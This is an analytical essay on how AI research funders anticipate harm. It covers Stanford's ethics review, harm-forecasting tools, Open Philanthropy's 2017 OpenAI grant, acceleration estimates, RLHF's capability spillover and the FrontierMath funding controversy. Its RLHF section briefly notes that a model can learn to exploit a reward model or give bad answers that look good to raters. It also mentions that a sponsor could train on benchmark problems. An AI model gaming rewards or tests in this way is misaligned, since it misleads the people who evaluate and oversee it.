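By the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) happens earlier, because researchers must complete it before they receive any of the project's funding.

Institutional review boards at American universities exist to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal guidance, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which excludes most second- and third-order harm. Many boards won't review an AI project if it has no human participants.

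*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which applicants submit a brief statement with their grant proposal, setting out the main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the research design applies those principles. For example, a team building an AI system to keep students enrolled might realise that the system could concentrate on the students who are easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to leave. The team could then recruit a specialist in inclusive education and test whether the system works for different groups.

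The funding programme first judges the proposals on merit, then sends the ones it wants to fund to a review panel drawn from departments such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. The panel can raise further risks with the researchers, suggest collaborators and ask for changes. It aims for reasonable mitigation because removing every possible harm is often impossible. In rare cases it may recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

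The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 35 of them for small seed grants. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large proposals and on 29% of the seed grants, or about 16 projects. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all of them wanted to keep the process.

The 58% is higher than the share of projects the panel went back to, about 39%. Writing the statement may have been useful in itself, or researchers who had more contact with the panel may have been more likely to answer. The 58% also relies on the researchers' own accounts. Comparing each original proposal with what the team eventually built, much as Nishi and colleagues did with papers, would be more convincing.

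The panel's comments on the seed grants most often concerned harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in the research, unrepresentative data and dual use (the possibility that someone will use the work for a harmful purpose). Dual use clearly depends on what other people do later, but much of the rest concerns how the researchers design the system. The ESR may therefore be better at catching first-order harm, although its remit is wider.

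### What funders ask for

Stanford's review works because the funder agreed to withhold money. Funders also influence projects earlier, through what they ask applicants to provide. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 companies, foundations, non-profits and public agencies that support "AI for social good". The documents covered about $410 million.

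Several of the documents presented AI as certain to be beneficial and said little about who would use it or where. Others picked narrower problems and acknowledged risks. Funders often expected technical products, though some also wanted evidence that the community had benefited. All but a few funders expected teams to consult communities only towards the end, when people could comment on the project but no longer change its scope.

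In the benefits example, that would mean showing the advice line's staff a finished chatbot. They are probably best able to say which claimants can't use it and what managers will do when fewer people call. If the foundation's funding call requires only a working chatbot, applicants don't have to speak to the staff before designing it.

Lin and colleagues studied how funders write and did not track the projects' outcomes. Their findings fit a suggestion by Ashurst and colleagues that researchers were used to grant applications, where "broader impact" often means benefits, and some may have assumed that NeurIPS wanted the same in its statements.

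### Software for anticipating harm

Software might help researchers who struggle to think of harms. AHA! (2023) uses a language model to generate examples of harm to different groups of people from a description of how someone plans to use an AI system. Farsight (2024) works while a developer is writing instructions for a language model. It finds news reports of past incidents whose wording is similar to the instructions, then suggests uses, affected people and possible harms, which the developer can edit.

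*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) begins with five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, from unrepresentative training data to use in a setting it wasn't designed for. For each bias, the researchers write a short scenario involving a particular field and role. Human participants and a language model then select possible harms, and the researchers arrange the answers in a table by bias and by who is affected. In trials on medical diagnosis and hiring, the expected harms varied with the setting and the bias.

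These tables record what people find plausible, which may differ from what happens. ECHO also starts from a problem with the system or its use, whereas the possible loss of skill in colonoscopy comes from software that works well. The closest match for that loss among ECHO's five categories is deployment bias, which includes relying too heavily on a system's output.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) relies on past incidents instead. Its system contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o, a language model, describes each incident and product by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. To assess a new product, a ranking model adds a weight for every feature the product shares with an incident, plus an amount for similar wording, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The system shows the user the five highest-scoring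 incidents. It also generates a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested precautions.

For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler method that compared only the wording suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. Across 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o chose the RiskLens suggestion 86% of the time. However, GPT-4o had also produced the ratings used to train the ranking model, so it was partly judging results shaped by its own ratings. One of the RiskLens researchers checked 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

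RiskLens did almost as well on 150 products that appeared after its training data ended. GPT-4o again rated whether an old incident seemed relevant. Nobody checked whether the newer products went on to cause similar harm, so this was not a test of foresight.

In a separate test, 21 people who were familiar with AI drew up a risk assessment, used RiskLens and then revised their work. They rated the revised version higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. But the test had no control group, and no independent expert rated the assessments. People who have just spent more time on a plan often think it has improved.

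Some participants wanted to see how a failure spreads into wider damage. The team added 13 features in response to their comments, including whether a harm is "viral" or "contained". That feature's weight was 0.006, the lowest of all 21, so knowing that two cases spread in the same way barely helped to predict GPT-4o's ratings. A one-word label captures little of how harm spreads as people respond to one another. Incident databases have a related weakness, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting an event. A reporter can write about a chatbot's illegal advice more easily than about a call that went unanswered because no adviser was there.

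An outside assessor can ask about such things directly. In the assurance method that Kim and colleagues tested, the assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the affected communities, then applies a rubric of good practice to how the system was built and to its results. The team tried the method on a housing tool and a company's document-tagging tool, and interviewed six experts about it. These early tests suggest that the method is usable and can find problems specific to a system. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better scores lead to less harm, which they say would take long-term studies across several fields.

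### How to test foresight

These studies mostly measured whether people reflected, revised a document or liked a tool. That evidence is useful, since a review can't prevent much harm if researchers ignore it. But none of the studies checked predicted harms against later events, so they don't show that anyone can foresee indirect harm.

A proper test would begin with predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "The agency will cut its advice staff by at least a quarter within two years of launch", each with a probability attached. Researchers may be reluctant to write down such predictions, because a specific warning could later help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable. But staying silent offers limited protection, because a court can find a harm foreseeable even if the defendant never wrote it down.

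Assessors who hadn't seen the predictions would then find out what happened. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an audit that could provide part of this assessment. It uses interviews to examine the social, environmental and economic effects of AI projects already in use, including those that claim to serve the public good.

Suppose a panel reads 200 proposals and predicts serious indirect harm from 60 of them. Five years later, assessors find such harm in 20 projects, including 12 of the 60. A panel choosing 60 at random would have caught about 6 of the 20, so this panel showed some foresight, but it missed 8 harmful projects and raised 48 false alarms. A funder would want to know all these figures, and whether a simple checklist would have done as well.

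Some of the 48 may not have been false alarms. If an agency keeps its advisers because of the panel's warning, the harm never happens and the prediction looks wrong. A study could avoid this problem by giving the panel old proposals from funders that had no such review, with the outcomes hidden. The panel's members would still know how AI had developed in the meantime, which would make some harms easier to guess.

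To test whether review reduces harm, a funder would have to choose at random which projects are reviewed. If serious indirect harm occurs in 10% of projects without review and 5% with it, researchers would need about 435 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the ESR's first-year pace of 41 proposals, enrolling both groups would take about 21 years. Several large funders could run the trial together, or they could measure something more common than serious harm, such as whether teams took the precautions they promised.

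An easier start would be to go back to the NeurIPS impact statements, which are public and now six years old. Assessors could take each prediction that is specific enough to check and look for evidence that it came true, both for its own paper and for another paper on the same subject, without knowing which of the two it came from. If the predictions fitted both papers equally well, the researchers probably knew their field's general risks but had little insight into what their own work would lead to.

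## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI: judging whether funding speeds up risky AI

The researchers who wrote impact statements for NeurIPS seldom considered whether their work might bring a dangerous technology closer. Funders face the same question when they support an organisation at the frontier of AI, because money that makes its work safer may also speed it up. Acceleration means that more dangerous AI systems exist sooner than they would have without the project. Much of the resulting harm is third-order, since it depends on how investors and other developers react.

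Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how hard it is to judge whether funding speeds up risky AI. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a project to help Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. It already saw advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, so it was better placed than most funders to anticipate this kind of harm.

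### The terms and the reasons

In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit, founded two years earlier, that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant was for $10 million a year over three years and was not tied to a particular project. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

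Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own, but it mainly wanted the partnership. It was looking for companies and laboratories that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans that looked more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it respond to whatever happened.

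Open Philanthropy acknowledged that AI could cause harm through accidents or deliberate misuse, and that OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely might prove dangerous if some breakthroughs had to be kept secure. It was also wary of providing too much of any organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large sources of money. The main text of the grant page does not discuss whether the $30 million might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI.

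Open Philanthropy frankly disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. But part of its case was that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, and it is difficult to judge the values of close friends and future relatives impartially.

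### What happened to the board seat

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He cited a possible conflict of interest because Daniela, by then his wife, was helping her brother start Anthropic, a major competitor. OpenAI (2021) had announced in September that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was joining the board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to replace him.

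In November 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner resigned. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. If she did inherit Karnofsky's seat, its most forceful known use was, by her account, not an attempt to prevent acceleration. Altman's return also showed that a board may be unable to enforce even its most basic decision when staff and investors oppose it.

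In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with regulators to reincorporate as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the non-profit's board remained the highest authority. By December, the non-profit held equity worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

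The people in the 2017 disclosure still have close ties to the leading AI companies. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and has disclosed that his wife holds significant equity there and some in OpenAI. Christiano has joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company.

### Did influence justify the grant?

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents, and that it probably took the risks of advanced AI more seriously than whichever company would have taken its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable, but argued that the grant was a separate matter because much of its purpose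 was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not accept that the grant had done more harm than good, though he said he didn't know.

This defence works only if OpenAI would have become important even without Open Philanthropy's money, and if Karnofsky changed what OpenAI did in lasting ways. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, but this also means the grant could have done more harm, since speeding up an unimportant lab would have done little. The evidence that Karnofsky influenced OpenAI is much weaker, as he gave Patel no example of a decision he had changed. Board discussions are usually confidential, so he may have had good examples that he couldn't share, but outsiders can't give him much credit for them.

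*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) made a different criticism soon after the grant. Hoffman reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A grant of that size could persuade people who worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work.

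Hoffman's objection is hard to dismiss because Open Philanthropy wanted a similar effect. It hoped the partnership would make safety work more legitimate and improve career options for researchers who wanted to do it. It would have been hard to make safety research at OpenAI more legitimate without also doing so, to some extent, for OpenAI itself.

Karnofsky still believes that people can influence AI safety from inside a frontier company. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, test policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. These benefits are easier to check than influence on a board, because an outsider can see whether a second company adopts a safeguard, though not always whether it would have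 done so anyway.

### How a grant can speed up AI

The simplest way a grant can speed up a lab's work is by paying for more researchers and computing power, which let the lab try more ideas. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of roughly $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was a substantial contribution.

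The grant's effect on recruitment may matter more. A grant from a funder known for its concern about AI could attract people who would otherwise have stayed in universities or safety organisations. Some might work on safety at the lab and others on making its models more capable, and people can move between the two. A researcher who would otherwise have joined a competitor adds much less to the overall pace of AI development.

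The legitimacy a grant gives a lab affects people the funder never pays. An official deciding whether to regulate the lab, or a job applicant, may be reassured that a safety-minded philanthropist sits on its board. That reassurance can continue after the grant ends and the philanthropist leaves the board.

Competitive pressure occurs when one lab's progress leads others to spend more, publish less or release products sooner. Former employees can also start rivals, as Dario Amodei did with Anthropic. It would be a stretch to attribute Anthropic's founding to Open Philanthropy's grant, since Amodei already worked at OpenAI at the time, but a strong lab does train people who can later compete with it.

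The largest effect could come from investment. A striking result shows investors that a method works, and they may then put far more money into it than the original funder could. Karnofsky recounted that critics blamed OpenAI for adding to the hype about AI, and this effect was part of their concern.

A funder who adds up all these effects may count some of them twice. For example, an investor's money pays for talent, and the money and talent together produce the next result that worries a competitor.

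### What would have happened anyway?

A grant has additionality to the extent that it causes something that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Additionality is often low because funders and researchers are replaceable. If one funder declines, another may pay, and if one researcher stays away, the lab may hire somebody almost as good.

Open Philanthropy estimated how much difference a smaller grant from the same period had made. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, had invited proposals for AI safety research in 2015, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) reported that about 8 of the 37 funded projects had been below the funding bar before Open Philanthropy contributed. Some of those eight might have been funded without the grant, because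 FLI could have given other projects less.

Besides giving money, Open Philanthropy influenced which proposals were selected. Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy attributed these four grants largely to its involvement, because it thought the proposals would have failed in the first round without him.

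It's harder to work out what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million. Its founding backers had announced pledges of $1 billion, so they might have given more. Or OpenAI might have run short and turned to commercial investors earlier, in which case the grant could have delayed some of the competition that critics blame it for. But frontier research is unpredictable, and an extra $10 million can pay for one more experiment, which occasionally produces the result that brings in the next investor. A grant that makes up a third of a lab's budget can therefore have almost no effect on the pace of AI, or a much larger effect than its size suggests.

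### A worked estimate

Some invented figures show which of these uncertainties matters most. If a project adds 0.1% to the world's frontier AI research effort for one year, and half of that work would have happened anyway, the true addition is 0.05%. If progress is proportional to effort, the project brings progress forward by 0.05% of a year, or a little over four hours.

In general, if *e* is the share of effort added, *r* the fraction of that effort that would have happened anyway and *T* the project's length in days, the acceleration in days is *e* × (1 − *r*) × *T*. Extra effort may also have diminishing returns, for example when researchers duplicate each other's work. If 1% more effort produces only 0.5% more progress, the acceleration halves to 0.09 days.

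Other assumptions change it much more:

| Assumption | Calculation | Progress brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to effort | 0.1% × ½ × 365 days | 0.18 days |
| The field is working ten times as fast when the dangerous system arrives | 0.18 days ÷ 10 | 0.02 days |
| The project has a 10% chance of removing a bottleneck that would have held up the whole field for 60 more days | 10% × 60 days | 6 days |
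| The project has a 10% chance of setting off imitation that adds 5% to effort for two years, half of which would have happened anyway | 10% × 5% × ½ × 730 days | 1.8 days |

A field that has grown tenfold can do the same extra work in a tenth of the time, which lowers the estimate of how much early funding speeds up AI. Early funding therefore looks less harmful than a simple count of days would suggest, unless the early work itself makes the field grow.

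The bottleneck calculation doesn't halve the result for replaceability, because the 60 days already represent how long the field would have waited for somebody else's solution. Few problems hold up the whole field, however. If this one holds up only a third of frontier work, the six days become about two, which is still 11 times the original estimate.

Imitation is harder to predict because it depends on how impressed other people are. A funder could at least ask whether the project is meant to produce a striking demonstration, a tool that competitors can reuse, or a result that matters mainly to specialists. The funder will usually learn more about acceleration from the answers than from a careful estimate of the project's share of research spending.

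### Setting speed against safety

To weigh the estimate against the project's safety benefit, a funder needs some view of how much an extra day of preparation is worth. If losing a year would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, losing a day raises it by about 27 in a million. The basic project loses 0.18 days, which raises the risk by 5 in a million, so it is worthwhile on these grounds if its research lowers the risk by more than that. If the project sets off the imitation in the table, the research would have to lower the risk by 50 in a million to offset the imitation alone, and by about 160 in a million to offset the bottleneck.

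The same method applies to the OpenAI grant, again with invented inputs. Suppose OpenAI's success eventually brings dangerous AI forward by a year, and the grant was responsible for 1% of that success. The grant's share is 3.65 days, which adds 100 in a million, or 0.01 percentage points, to the risk. A board member who made a frontier lab noticeably more careful could easily reduce the risk by more than that, but one who changed nothing could not offset even a smaller acceleration. Any judgment of the grant therefore depends at least as much on what Karnofsky achieved on the board as on how much faster OpenAI went, and the public record contains little about either.

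Some people would also count faster progress as a benefit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected AI research to benefit society overall. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, recently published a call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which includes a scenario in which AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years. Someone with a disease that such research would cure has a strong reason to want it sooner. For a funder who expects large benefits and little danger, an extra day of preparation could have zero or negative value.

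### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002 as a way to think about this trade-off. He argued that society should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace. If a project brings dangerous systems forward by 0.18 days and the means of controlling them forward by three days, the period without adequate control shrinks by about 2.8 days, even though both arrive sooner.

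One objection is that nobody can reliably sort technologies into the two groups. A method for making a model follow instructions can also make it a better product, as human-feedback training did. Another objection is that restraint may leave the work to less careful people. That can be true, but every developer in a race can make the same argument, so anyone making it needs evidence about who would take over and how soon.

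There is also a political objection, which is that a few wealthy funders would be deciding which technologies everyone else gets, and they may have financial or personal ties to the companies involved. Disclosing these ties helps outsiders notice bias but gives them no say in the decision. The order in which technologies arrive may still matter, but these objections suggest that a funder should be cautious about claiming to know it, and should prefer projects whose safety benefit doesn't depend on a long chain of guesses.

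Coefficient Giving used a form of differential reasoning in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026 and had a planned budget of about $8–10 million. It said it had seriously considered whether the projects might accelerate AI, for instance by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase higher benchmark scores. It went ahead because the sums were modest, the work concerned particular uses of AI rather than fundamental improvements to models, and better-calibrated models seemed likely to reduce risk. It also tried to define the call to avoid rewarding the development of agentic or deceptive abilities.

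This is a clear improvement on the 2017 grant page, because applicants and critics can see the reasoning and challenge it. They might well argue that a system that forecasts better can also plan better, whatever its builder intended. Coefficient Giving did not estimate the size of either effect, so its conclusion that the net effect was probably positive is still a judgement.

### What funders exclude

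A funder can also try to use its eligibility rules to exclude work that speeds up AI. FLI's 2015 call offered $6 million and, as Communications of the ACM reported, was only for research that focused "not on the standard goal of making AI more capable" but on making it more robust or beneficial. The rule was short and clear, and it gave reviewers a reason to reject an otherwise excellent proposal.

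One weakness of a rule about a project's goal is that applicants describe their own work. After reviewing the FLI projects, Open Philanthropy became more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued research the applicants would have done anyway. Funding such projects may therefore do little harm, but it wastes money meant for safety. The rule also can't exclude an honest safety project whose results happen to make AI more capable.

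Coefficient Giving's recent calls rely more on case-by-case judgement. In its *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety research, it expected to spend about $40 million in 2025 across 21 research areas. The overview has no general ban on capability work, and each area has its own eligibility criteria. For its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed applicants partly on whether they had identified the most important ways their project could fail or do harm. It didn't require projects to be free of risk, and it wanted applicants to prioritise dangers rather than list them all. This should discourage the vague warnings common in the NeurIPS statements, but the criterion doesn't mention acceleration by name, so applicants have to recognise that danger themselves.

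The global health call, which took applications until August 2026, deals with additionality more directly. Reviewers might ask whether the work would happen more slowly, less well or not at all without the grant. Coefficient Giving also acknowledged uncertainty about the second- and third-order consequences of transformative AI. The call excluded projects that use AI directly as a tool for health or education because it focused on preparing for a changed world, not for safety reasons. Coefficient Giving still funds such tools through its ordinary grants.

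A funder could combine these approaches. It might refuse projects whose main aim is to make frontier models more capable, then ask all other applicants what their work would let other developers do and how soon those developers could do it without the grant. If a project had a real chance of removing a bottleneck, the funder could make later payments conditional on a review of the results, or pay for a version that reveals less about how to reproduce them. Withholding those details would also make it harder for safety researchers to reproduce each other's work.

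The funder's size also matters. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. At that scale, the argument that a single grant is too small to accelerate anything overlooks how small effects add up, as did one NeurIPS team's claim that its method only improved on existing capabilities. A hundred projects like the one in the worked estimate would bring progress forward by 18 days, so the funder needs to estimate the acceleration from its whole portfolio as well as from each grant.

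## Human-feedback training and FrontierMath: safety and measurement work that helps capabilities

A funder can speed up AI development even when it pays only for safety research or for tests of what AI can do. Capability spillover is a gain in general AI ability from work done for another purpose. It probably occurred when safety researchers taught AI systems to learn from human judgements. Critics also feared it when a research organisation built FrontierMath, a mathematics test, with funding from OpenAI.

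### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning rewards good results, so somebody has to define what counts as one. A video game comes with a score, but no obvious formula describes a clean table. If a programmer rewards a robot for an empty table, the robot may push the plates onto the floor.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge the behaviour instead. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's two advisers at OpenAI, worked on the paper. The team hoped to help with a central safety worry, that an AI system will pursue the goal its makers wrote down rather than the one they meant.

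Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) repeats three steps:

1. **Comparisons.** The system tries the task. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. **Reward model.** A second neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. **Optimisation.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn higher predicted scores. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the person compares those.

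If the reward model gives two clips the scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). With scores of 2 and 1, that is 73%. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training moves the scores closer together. People have to keep comparing clips while the system trains, because otherwise it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The method needed little human time. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. In the simulated robot tasks, they made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or 35 to 58 minutes in total. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand.

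The low cost made the method practical for safety work and attractive to others. Christiano and colleagues wrote in their introduction that removing the need for a well-specified reward could extend the reach of machine learning in general, so a reviewer in 2017 could easily have thought to ask whether the work would also advance capabilities.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI later applied RLHF to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and often didn't do what users asked. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters preferred the answers of the smallest resulting model, called InstructGPT like its larger versions, to those of the original GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. By this measure, training on human preferences improved the answers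 more than making the model 135 times larger.

Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%. By the formula above, the examples alone closed about half of the gap. Before the feedback stage, InstructGPT was also trained on answers written by people, so RLHF doesn't account for the whole improvement.

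It's also unclear how much of this was a gain in ability. The small model hadn't learned more facts than the large one, but it was better at using what it had learned in the way people wanted, which matters a great deal to a company selling a product.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Google and Microsoft were soon competing to release their own chatbots.

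### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He recalled that before then, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how such training might fail. He expected it to fail eventually, because a model can learn to give bad answers that look good to a rater. But he thought people would study that failure seriously only once a basic version worked. Several more ambitious safety proposals also need the same components, including a reward model that learns from a costly human overseer.

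He gave several reasons for thinking the acceleration was small. Imitating good human answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF made little difference to revenue at first. Somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back could have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated what models could do, invested less, and then caught up quickly when they found out. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since developers who already spend heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

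His own wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimate covers only one person's contribution, so it is weak evidence of RLHF's total effect.

### The replies, and what they assume

The main critic in the comments argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also thought the delay between the two counted against Christiano's claim that somebody else would have done the work. He noted that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He put the delay at a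 year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model, training for conversation, and a website anyone could use. He said the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and would have noticed soon anyway. He thought a chatbot that learned only by imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

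There is little evidence on that last claim. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models of 2022, one trained on highly rated answers and its successor trained with RLHF. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users soon after its release. According to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Other commenters blamed poor training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may have differed in other ways.

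Their estimates were closer than their opening positions suggested. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that the extra money went more directly towards general AI and that the race between Google and Microsoft did further damage. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

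Both sets of numbers still leave out when RLHF would have been developed without the safety researchers. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the work harmful overall.

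He is right about the logic, but it has to apply to the benefits as well as the harms. A researcher can't claim several years of safety benefit from starting early and then dismiss the acceleration because somebody else would have started just as soon. The defence works if the early start gave safety researchers time with the method before it had much commercial value.

Suppose that safety researchers developed RLHF in 2017, and that the underlying models weren't good enough for a popular chatbot until 2022. If a product team would otherwise have developed RLHF in 2021, the early start gave researchers four extra years to study it and had almost no effect on when the chatbot arrived. If the product team would have needed until 2024, the early start brought the chatbot forward by two years. Christiano's position is close to the first case, and his critic's is close to the second.

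Two details in Christiano's account weaken the first version. His team refined RLHF until it seemed ready for production, and some members then moved on to putting it into products, so the safety work led directly to the commercial work. He also conceded that the follow-up methods he had hoped to study needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers would have lost less by waiting than he had thought. The 2017 paper is easier to defend on these grounds than the later work to prepare the method for products.

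### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems intended to measure AI, not to improve it. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models could solve about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

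About seven hours before that announcement, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the people who wrote the problems still didn't know about the funding. Epoch had told them to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems off email and shared online editors, so they had good reason to think no AI company would see their work.

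Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but hadn't done so systematically and had never named the lab. He said the contract barred Epoch from disclosing either who the funder was or that OpenAI had access to much of the data.

Epoch AI's formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, puts more of the responsibility on Epoch. In it, Epoch acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It needed OpenAI's permission only to name OpenAI in public, and it requested that permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. A mathematician who objected to working for any AI company could therefore have known about the sponsorship from the start.

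The statement also said that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 whose solutions Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors don't get the same access.

Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published the statement, so it had no independent check on the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch's lead mathematician nevertheless thought the score was genuine. A holdout set of fifty problems could expose gross cheating but little else, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on it.

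OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing, and one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. An OpenAI employee, quoted in the same discussion, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. The denial is plausible, if only because OpenAI announced o3 so soon after receiving the problems.

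Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, to disclose both publicly without being asked, and to contact existing contributors individually. These changes address contributors' consent, but they don't stop a sponsor from using a benchmark to improve its models.

### How a test can guide development

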